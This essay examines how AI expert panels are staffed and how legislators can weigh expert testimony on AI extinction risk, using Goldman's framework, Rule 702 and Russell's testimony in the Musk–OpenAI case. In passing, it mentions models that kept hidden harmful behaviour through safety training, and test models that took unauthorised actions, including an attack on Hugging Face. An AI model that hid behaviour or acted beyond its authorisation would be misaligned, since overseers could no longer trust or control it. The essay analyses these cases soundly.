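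Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust was designed to gradually gain the power to choose most of the company's board. It doesn't review models. In September 2023 it had five trustees, none with a financial stake in the company. Paul Christiano was a leading alignment researcher, and the others ran a policy research institute, two global health charities and an organisation in the effective altruism movement. Christiano left in April 2024 for a job at the US AI Safety Institute. In June 2025 the trust appointed Richard Fontaine, a national security expert, and none of its four trustees at that point was an alignment researcher.

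Choosing directors mainly means judging people, so the trustees don't all need to understand how models work. Two of the directors they chose, Jay Kreps, who runs a software company, and Reed Hastings, a co-founder of Netflix, had plenty of experience running a business. But the trustees also have to notice if the board is handling safety badly. If the company assures them that its tests are adequate, at least one trustee, or an adviser the trustees pay themselves, needs to know enough to doubt it.

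### Keeping company staff off the panel

If the UN adopted the EU's ban on company staff, its panel would lose at least six members. They include Nickel, one of only two people on the panel whose biographies mention safety or alignment.

The UN panel may not gain much inside knowledge from the others. Tadesse runs a Microsoft laboratory that works with governments and charities, and Barral leads research focused on health care. Savarese is chief scientist at Salesforce, which mostly sells business software. Of the four from American companies, only Nickel's entry mentions frontier AI. An employee who knew about an unreleased model would usually have to keep that knowledge secret, so colleagues on the panel would get her general experience but not the facts they most wanted.

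That experience still has some value, because someone who runs tests inside a company knows which results engineers trust and which they expect to fail when another team repeats them. The EU panel gets some of this knowledge from former employees, such as Miles Brundage and Jacob Hilton, who both worked at OpenAI. Their knowledge will become dated as training methods change, but the panel can ask the Commission to demand current documents. The UN panel has no such power, and Tucker and colleagues complain that it relied heavily on developers' own evidence after warning readers about that evidence.

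A ban on jobs and contracts doesn't remove every reason to please the companies. Some of the best safety tests come from non-profits that need the companies' permission to examine a model before its release. Rif Saurous, who works for one of them, METR, told the California Senate that auditors feel "soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with AI developers. Hjalmar Wijk, an EU panel member, has worked on METR's tests. He may be the kind of specialist the panel needs, but if his employer depends on such access, he should disclose that in his declaration of interest. A better remedy, suggested in California's report, is for the state to assign auditors to companies, so that an auditor who reports bad news doesn't lose the next job.

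### National quotas

Quotas can help a panel as well as restrict it. A researcher who works on African languages will know about failures that an English speaker never encounters. Tucker and colleagues note that developers optimise their models for very few of the world's roughly 7,000 languages. Having members from many countries also makes it harder for a government to dismiss a report as foreign propaganda.

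But nationality is a poor guide to what somebody knows. Only two UN panel members are American, yet at least 11 hold a post at an American university or company, including a Latvian and a Senegalese at Princeton and an Iranian at Carnegie Mellon. Appointing foreign nationals who work in America helps the panel include strong researchers within its limit of two members per nationality, but the panel has less experience of other countries' institutions than its list of nationalities suggests.

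In the EU, the limit on foreign members probably does more harm than the limit on members from each EU country. Bengio, Brundage, Hilton and Gleave all come from outside the quota area, as do Nelson and Pannu, the two doctors with experience in biosecurity. Without the one fifth of seats open to foreigners, the panel would have lost much of its expertise in safety and biological risks. Only one of those seats is left, so the Commission would have trouble adding two more foreign specialists if a new danger appeared. It could raise the limit, since it has promised to reconsider the size of the panel, or hear the specialists as witnesses.

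### Choosing experts for each task

The EU picks three people from a panel of 60, so it doesn't have to use the same members for every question, as standing committees do. The Commission can assign a question about malicious software to security researchers and one about manipulation to psychologists. It has already checked the panel members' interests, so they can start within days. California had to find its advisers after the attacks and had eight weeks to get useful work from them.

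Three people may still be too few for a question that spans several fields. Finding out whether a model helps beginners grow a virus takes three kinds of training, which leaves no place for an expert on safeguards. The Commission could split the work into two tasks, but someone would then have to combine the answers.

The Commission, which will act on the three members' advice, also chooses them after consulting the chair. An official who wanted a reassuring answer could pick a rapporteur known for giving one. The other 57 members can object, and any three members can ask the chair to arrange a hearing with outsiders. Because the panel has to publish the conclusions of these hearings, they would suit a dispute about how to test a model better than a discussion of how somebody might grow the virus.

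## Assessing an expert's testimony on AI safety

A legislator, a judge or a company director often has to decide how much to believe a single witness, with no colleague from the witness's field to ask. She can't become an expert in the time she has, but she can learn a good deal about the witness and which parts of the testimony he is in a position to know.

### Five sources of evidence

The philosopher Alvin Goldman, in *Experts* (2001), asks how a layperson can choose between two experts who contradict each other. He compares her to a juror who hears two eyewitnesses. The juror did not see the crime, but she can find out whether each witness was really there and how good his eyesight is. For experts, Goldman lists five sources of evidence:

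- the arguments the experts give for their own views and against each other's
- how many other experts agree with each of them
- what other experts think of their competence, including the credentials they have earned
- their interests and biases
- their track records

None of these is decisive, and each has its own weakness when the subject is AI.

Most steps in an expert's argument are what Goldman calls esoteric, meaning that a layperson can't check them. A senator can't tell, for example, whether a company's test would reveal a model that hides its abilities. Goldman suggests that she watch how the experts respond to each other instead. If one expert answers every objection and the other answers none, the first probably knows more, though quick and smooth answers may only show good coaching. In AI, these exchanges often end when one expert cites evidence that the other has never seen.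 If a professor says that language models can't plan a cyberattack, and a company's researcher replies that an unreleased one can, the professor can't answer, but that doesn't make her the lesser expert.

Counting the experts on each side works only if they reached their views somewhat independently. Goldman shows this with probabilities. Let H be the claim that a certain AI system is dangerous. When the layperson learns that expert X believes H, she should multiply her odds on H by

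P(X believes H, if H is true) / P(X believes H, if H is false).

If a second expert, Y, agrees with X, she should multiply again by

P(Y agrees with X, if H is true) / P(Y agrees with X, if H is false).

Suppose an expert would believe a claim 80 percent of the time if it were true and 40 percent of the time if it were false. Her belief then doubles the odds that the claim is true. If a second, equally reliable expert has investigated separately, his agreement doubles the odds again. If he believes whatever she believes, his agreement adds nothing. The same is true if he sometimes disagrees with her but is just as likely to follow her when she is wrong as when she is right.

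In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies signed a letter calling for tools to slow down automated AI development (Nolan 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*). The signatories work for a handful of firms, and many presumably read the same research and talk to one another. Their agreement is stronger evidence than one person's opinion, but far weaker than 1,300 separate investigations would be. Agreement among sceptics is also weaker evidence if they learned their doubts from the same few professors.

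Credentials are easier to check. The philosopher Elizabeth Anderson ranks them on a scale, which Mark Satta reprints in *Epistemic Trespassing and Expert Witness Testimony* (2022). Laypeople are at the bottom, followed by people with a science degree and then scientists from other fields. Outside scientists with a relevant skill rank higher, such as statisticians judging the use of statistics. Above them are scientists trained in the field, then active researchers, then those whose findings others build on, and finally the field's leaders.

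To use this scale for AI, a layperson first has to decide which field the question belongs to. Geoffrey Hinton, who shared a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, ranks at the top of it for neural networks but not for virology or the behaviour of governments. No professional body certifies anyone to judge the risk of a catastrophe. Much AI safety research also appears on company websites and blogs, so counting journal articles would underrate some of the people who know the subject best.

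On experts' interests, Goldman cites a study of published research on new cancer drugs. It found unfavourable conclusions in 38 percent of the studies that non-profit organisations had sponsored and 5 percent of those that drug companies had sponsored. Readers know which way to correct for this bias, because a drug company always gains if its drug looks good. An AI company may gain from making its products look either dangerous or safe. Curi, Mills and Fried (2026), in *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans*, report that critics suspect Anthropic and OpenAI of exaggerating how powerful their products are in order to raise their valuations and invite regulation that would favour them. But the companies also have an obvious reason to call their products safe. Curi and colleagues respond to the critics that the staff see models the public doesn't. This is true, so the best-informed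 witnesses are often those with the largest stake.

A former employee may still have inside knowledge of a company without a financial stake in it. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 with a warning about human extinction, said that he left two months before he would have received any shares, according to Axios' *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company* (2026). A committee could verify this from his contract. Having no shares would remove the most obvious motive for exaggeration, though a sincere and disinterested person can still be wrong.

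Goldman thinks track records may be the layperson's best evidence for judging an expert. Most people today can't check an astronomer's prediction of an eclipse over Santa Fe in 2130, but anyone there on the day can see whether it happens. An expert who repeatedly gets such predictions right evidently knows something that other people don't. However, nobody has a record of predicting AI catastrophes, and laypeople could never confirm a forecast of human extinction. Experts do have records on smaller questions, such as what models would be able to do by a certain date. Goldman concedes that a juror can't leave the courtroom to look up an expert's record, but a legislator's staff can do so before a hearing.

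Later philosophers have doubted that this approach works. *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* agrees that laypeople shouldn't try to settle a technical dispute themselves, but denies that assessing the experts will reliably lead them to a better judgement. This is a serious objection if the layperson wants to know which expert is right about everything. But a witness usually makes several claims, and a legislator can use Goldman's sources just to decide which claims to rely on.

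### What American courts let an expert say

In an American court, the judge does part of this assessment before the jury hears the expert. Under a 1923 ruling, federal judges admitted a scientific technique only if specialists generally accepted it. The Supreme Court replaced this test in 1993 in *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals*, which made the judge a gatekeeper who examines the expert's method. The judge considers whether the method has been tested and peer reviewed, how often it gives wrong answers, and whether other specialists accept it, but no single factor is decisive. In 1999 the court extended this duty to experts who rely on technical skill or experience, and required them to show "the same level of intellectual rigor" in court as in their ordinary work.

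Federal Rule of Evidence 702 sets the main requirements for expert testimony. The witness must be qualified by knowledge, skill, experience, training or education. The testimony must help the jury, rest on sufficient facts or data, use reliable methods, and apply them reliably to the case. Since it was amended in December 2023, the rule has stated that the side calling the witness must show the judge that the testimony more likely than not meets these requirements. Some judges had been leaving doubts about an expert's data or reasoning to the jury, and the amendment makes clear that the judge must resolve them first.

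The "more likely than not" standard applies to the reliability of the testimony, not to the event the witness describes. An engineer may tell a jury that a dam had a 10 percent chance of failing, as long as a reliable method produced the figure.

Satta notes that the Daubert test is about methods, so legal scholars have paid less attention to whether the witness comes from the right field. His example of what can go wrong is the case of Curtis Weeks, a Texas prisoner with HIV who spat in a guard's face in 1988. A jury convicted Weeks of attempted murder, which required that his act could have killed the guard, even though saliva doesn't transmit HIV.

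The trial court had accepted four people as experts on HIV. Paul Cameron, a psychologist with no medical training, had read some of the research and testified that a person could catch the virus by being spat on. Lorraine Day, an orthopaedic surgeon who had started studying AIDS on her own, said such cases had been documented. Mark Dowell, a specialist in infectious diseases, called the chance low but "certainly not zero". Richard Pollard, who directed research on HIV, testified for the defence that nobody had ever shown such a transmission and that the virus in saliva is inactive. An appeals court upheld the conviction because the jury had chosen to believe the prosecution's witnesses.

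Satta argues that the judge should have excluded Cameron and Day, and could have done so without knowing any virology, because their CVs showed that they worked in other fields. Dowell is a harder case because he had the right medical specialty, but nothing in the record showed that he had done HIV research. Satta would have let him testify and left it to the defence to expose the gaps in his knowledge.

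AI witnesses will more often resemble Dowell than Cameron. Anyone can see that a computer scientist is not a virologist, but it is much harder to see that a well-known machine-learning researcher has never studied whether models deceive their testers, because her CV will look very like that of someone who has.

### Three opinions admitted and one excluded

A federal judge in California had to apply these rules to AI safety in 2026. Elon Musk had sued OpenAI, claiming that it had broken its charitable commitments by pursuing profit. He wanted the jury to hear from Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley who has studied AI for nearly fifty years. Russell offered four opinions:

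1. AI is a powerful and transformative technology.
2. Without more investment and progress in understanding and controlling AI, it carries substantial risks.
3. Companies and governments have very strong incentives to pursue artificial general intelligence despite the risks.
4. The risks could become catastrophic if nobody deals with them adequately.

In *Pretrial Order No. 2* (2026), Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found Russell qualified and admitted his first three opinions. OpenAI had objected that the third rested on Russell's word and an anonymous news article. The judge answered that Russell had long experience in the field, including work on safety policy, and had cited evidence of massive private investment.

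The judge excluded the fourth opinion, which Russell had supported with other people's estimates of the probability that AI will cause human extinction. OpenAI complained that he hadn't analysed the estimates himself, and Musk's side confirmed that he did not adopt them as his own. The judge held that an expert can't act as a "conduit" for other people's out-of-court statements. She added that, to the extent the opinion relied on such unsupported figures, the danger of unfair prejudice substantially outweighed its value as evidence.

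The judge excluded Russell's fourth opinion because nobody in the courtroom could defend its numbers under questioning, not because he had strayed from his field or because she found the risk small. If any of the four opinions fell outside his field, it was the third, on the incentives of companies and governments, which economists and political scientists study more than computer scientists do. A stricter judge might have wanted an economist or political scientist to give that opinion.

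Russell then told the jury about cybersecurity threats and the danger of misaligned systems, according to eWeek's *Stuart Russell’s 'Tension' Warning Shows the Gap in Musk’s OpenAI Case*. Musk lost the case in May. The judge had made clear early on that she didn't want the trial to become a debate about AI's dangers, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). A legislator who does want that debate can still use the test that the fourth opinion failed, by asking a witness whether a number is his own and how he arrived at it.

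### Hearings and the duty to say "this is not my field"

Rule 702 doesn't apply at congressional hearings, so the committee leaders who choose the witnesses don't have to show that the witnesses' methods are reliable. The House of Representatives asks outside witnesses for a CV and some information about their funding, but no official checks whether their expertise matches the subject. Members usually have about five minutes each for questions, much less than an opposing lawyer gets in court, so a witness can often avoid a difficult question until the next member changes the subject. The criminal law against lying to Congress doesn't stop witnesses from giving confident opinions about fields outside their own.

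Legislators have good reason not to copy the courts' filter for expert testimony. Trials usually concern past events, while legislatures also have to prepare for events that may never happen. If a committee could hear only well-tested estimates, it would mostly learn about new dangers after they had harmed people. But without a filter, witnesses have to be candid about the limits of their knowledge, and committee members have to ask about those limits.

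The philosopher Mikkel Gerken has proposed that when an expert speaks outside her field, she should say that she is not giving expert testimony if listeners could reasonably think she is. In one of his examples, a television station asks a specialist in the composition of the atmosphere about global warming's effects on marine life. She can say that this is not her subject and then give her opinion. In another, a psychologist who studies colour vision is testifying in court and comments on a defendant's troubled social environment.

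Satta thinks the guideline may suit the television interview but is too weak for the courtroom, where the psychologist should not give the opinion at all. After hours of testimony, jurors may remember that she was an expert but forget which remark carried a disclaimer. Jurors also know that a judge is supposed to let only qualified experts give such opinions, so if the judge does not intervene, they can reasonably infer that she is qualified despite her disclaimer.

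A legislative hearing is closer to a television interview than to a trial, because no judge has vouched for the witness and members may want to hear her informed guess when no specialist is available. Gerken's guideline is therefore about right for hearings. It would work better if witnesses also separated what they have studied from what they merely believe in their written statements, because a disclaimer spoken only once is easy to cut from a news clip.

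Satta argues that if a witness testifies outside her expertise without saying so, jurors have reason to trust her less on other points too, since she either doesn't know her limits or conceals them. They may also suspect that the lawyer who called her couldn't find a specialist in the subject who would say the same thing. This second inference is weaker at a committee hearing, because the committee may have invited her simply for being well known.

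### A witness who puts the risk above 10 percent

The public argument set off by Coxon's resignation is a good test case. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, backed his former colleague's central warning on social media. Nolan quotes him as writing that people at the company "really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans", and that he put the chance above 10 percent within the next decade. City AM's *Anthropic researcher quits as colleague warns AI could ‘kill all humans’* adds that he considered the risk from current models low. He was worried about a future superintelligence, an AI system far more capable than people, which could arise when AI systems improve themselves. He also wrote that Anthropic was "trying its best" but had no plan yet for aligning a superintelligence.

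The news site The State of AI complained that most headlines left out what he had said about current models. The word "personally" didn't help readers much either, because it showed that he wasn't speaking for Anthropic but not whether he was speaking as an expert.

Suppose a legislative committee asks Hubinger to repeat all this as a witness. His statements are consistent, since a technology can be fairly safe today and very dangerous in eight years. But they cover present models, future capabilities, institutions and the overall probability of extinction, and he is not equally well placed to judge all four.

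A committee could hardly find a better-informed witness on present models. His team tests whether models behave as intended, and in 2024 he led a widely discussed experiment in which models trained to hide a harmful behaviour kept it through safety training. His job also gives him access to models that outsiders can't examine. But his employer, Anthropic, has a large stake in the answer. It filed confidentially in June 2026 to sell shares to the public, at a valuation that could approach $2 trillion, and investors would like to hear that its products are safe. According to The State of AI, he based the low estimate on Anthropic's own risk report.

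His record on this point is consistent. According to AISTR's *Newsletter 20*, he argued in an earlier essay that alignment was unsolved although current models behaved fairly well. That consistency doesn't show that he is right, and models under test at Anthropic and OpenAI have since taken unauthorised actions in the real world, including the attack on Hugging Face. The committee should ask him: "Do you count unreleased models that you are testing as current, and how did those incidents change your estimate?"

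He claims that AI may improve itself into a superintelligence within ten years. He understands how companies train models and can see how much of Anthropic's research its models already do, which is evidence that most forecasters lack. But predicting the pace of progress is a different skill, and AI specialists have often been wrong about it. If superintelligence seems close, his employer also looks more valuable and his own research more urgent. Predictions on this subject can be checked against what happens, so the committee should have his earlier ones in front of it, with their dates. It could ask him, "What should AI be able to do a year from now if you are right, and what result would make you lower your estimate?"

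Hubinger's two claims about institutions differ greatly in quality. The first is that Anthropic has no plan for aligning a superintelligence. He is in an excellent position to know this, because his team would have to help write the plan. The claim is also more believable because it is awkward to make about an employer that is preparing to sell shares. The second claim, that the company is "trying its best", is a judgement about its management. Hubinger has no special training in how organisations behave under pressure, and he has reasons to think well of his colleagues.

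Other insiders have mixed views of the companies. Coxon wrote that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly, and that Anthropic's staff understood the risks but were "locked in a race". Samuel Marks, who leads another Anthropic team, said that companies keep building because of commercial pressure and fear of less responsible rivals. Agreement among three people from one company is good evidence of what its researchers believe, but it adds little to the evidence about extinction. To learn how the company behaves, the committee could ask Hubinger about a specific event rather than for his opinion: "Has your team ever asked for a model to be delayed on safety grounds, and what happened?"

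His expertise helps least with the claim that made the news, the overall probability of extinction, because so much of it depends on subjects outside AI. He learns little about those subjects from his access to unreleased models. His employer's stake could bias his estimate in either direction, and he can have no track record of predicting extinctions. Mizrahi argues in *Arguments from Expert Opinion and Persistent Bias* that experts' judgements under uncertainty are not significantly more likely to be true than novices', and that experts are prone to much the same biases. This is too sweeping, since some experts do predict well in their own fields, but it is a fair warning about a question on which nobody has ever had feedback.

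Published estimates also vary widely. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) mentions odds of 10 percent, 20 percent and sometimes far more, while The State of AI notes that some serious researchers put them near zero. Nolan describes Hubinger's figure as close to the 10 percent that AI Impacts' 2022 survey found for losing control of AI. But the survey question had no ten-year limit, and a 10 percent chance within a decade is much more alarming than the same chance at any time in the future.

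A judge would probably exclude the figure under Rule 702. Unlike the numbers in Russell's report it is the witness's own, but no tested method produced it. A legislator can still get something useful from it by asking: "Which steps lead to extinction, and how likely is each one if the earlier steps have happened?" Suppose a witness gives a 50 percent chance that superintelligence arrives within the decade, a 50 percent chance that it then pursues aims nobody intended, and a 40 percent chance that this ends in extinction. Multiplying them gives

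0.5 × 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.10.

The committee can now ask forecasters about the first number and other alignment researchers about the second. It needs people who know how societies defend themselves to assess the third.

Legislators will also want to ask what they should do. Forlini (2026), in *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030*, criticised Coxon for not answering that question. The question is fair, but it is a poor test of a technical witness. A researcher may be right about a danger without knowing how to write a law against it. One who offers a detailed bill may be further outside his field than one who declines.

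### A witness who dismisses the risk

The committee should question a sceptic in the same way. One such witness might be a professor of machine learning who has won prizes for her work on neural networks and runs a start-up developing an alternative to language models. She might testify that today's models only imitate human text, that this approach will never lead to superintelligence, that engineers would correct any dangerous system in time, and that the risk of extinction is practically zero.

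| Her claim | Expertise and access | Stake and track record | Question to put to her |
|---|---|---|---|
| Today's models are harmless imitators | Expert on how they work; has seen only the released ones | Strict safety rules could burden her company too; staff can compare her past statements with what models did next | What evidence about unreleased models have you examined? |
| This approach won't lead to superintelligence | Relevant knowledge, but no training in forecasting; can't see the companies' latest results | Her start-up gains investors if language models are a dead end; staff can look up what she said they would never do | What will these models still be unable to do in two years? |
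| Engineers would correct a dangerous system in time | Knows how engineers fix faults, but not how large companies decide; no inside access | Has an interest in light regulation; may have no record on this subject | Who would notice the danger, and could that person stop the system without the chief executive's consent? |
| The risk of extinction is practically zero | No special expertise, and no access that would help | The same interests as above; nobody has a record | Do you mean one in a hundred or one in a million, and what evidence separates the two? |

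She is strongest on how language models work, where she may correct mistakes in the frightening scenarios. She is weaker than Hubinger on what the newest models do, because she hasn't seen them. Her stake is also easier to overlook than his, because a professor looks independent. If the committee knew only her university affiliation, it wouldn't know that she profits when people lose faith in her competitors' approach.

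Her last claim sounds modest but is actually very demanding. Suppose she is 90 percent sure that superintelligence won't arrive within ten years. With the other two numbers from the earlier example, the risk is still

0.1 × 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.02,

or 2 percent, which few people would call practically zero. To get far below that, she has to be almost certain about the technology or show that a superintelligence would be easy to control. Doubts about language models can't establish the second point, and a prize for work on neural networks doesn't make her an authority on it. Hubinger's figure and hers both need an argument, and the committee shouldn't treat hers as the cautious default.

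The committee can also begin to build the track records that both witnesses lack. It could ask each witness to estimate, in writing, the probability that a model under test will again break into another company's computers within a year. Suppose the first witness says 60 percent and the second says 5 percent. If it happens, the first will have given that outcome 12 times the probability that the second did. If it doesn't, the second will have given that outcome about 2.4 times the probability that the first did (95 percent against 40). One forecast from each witness proves little, but the members could check the result themselves and invite both witnesses back the following year to explain it.
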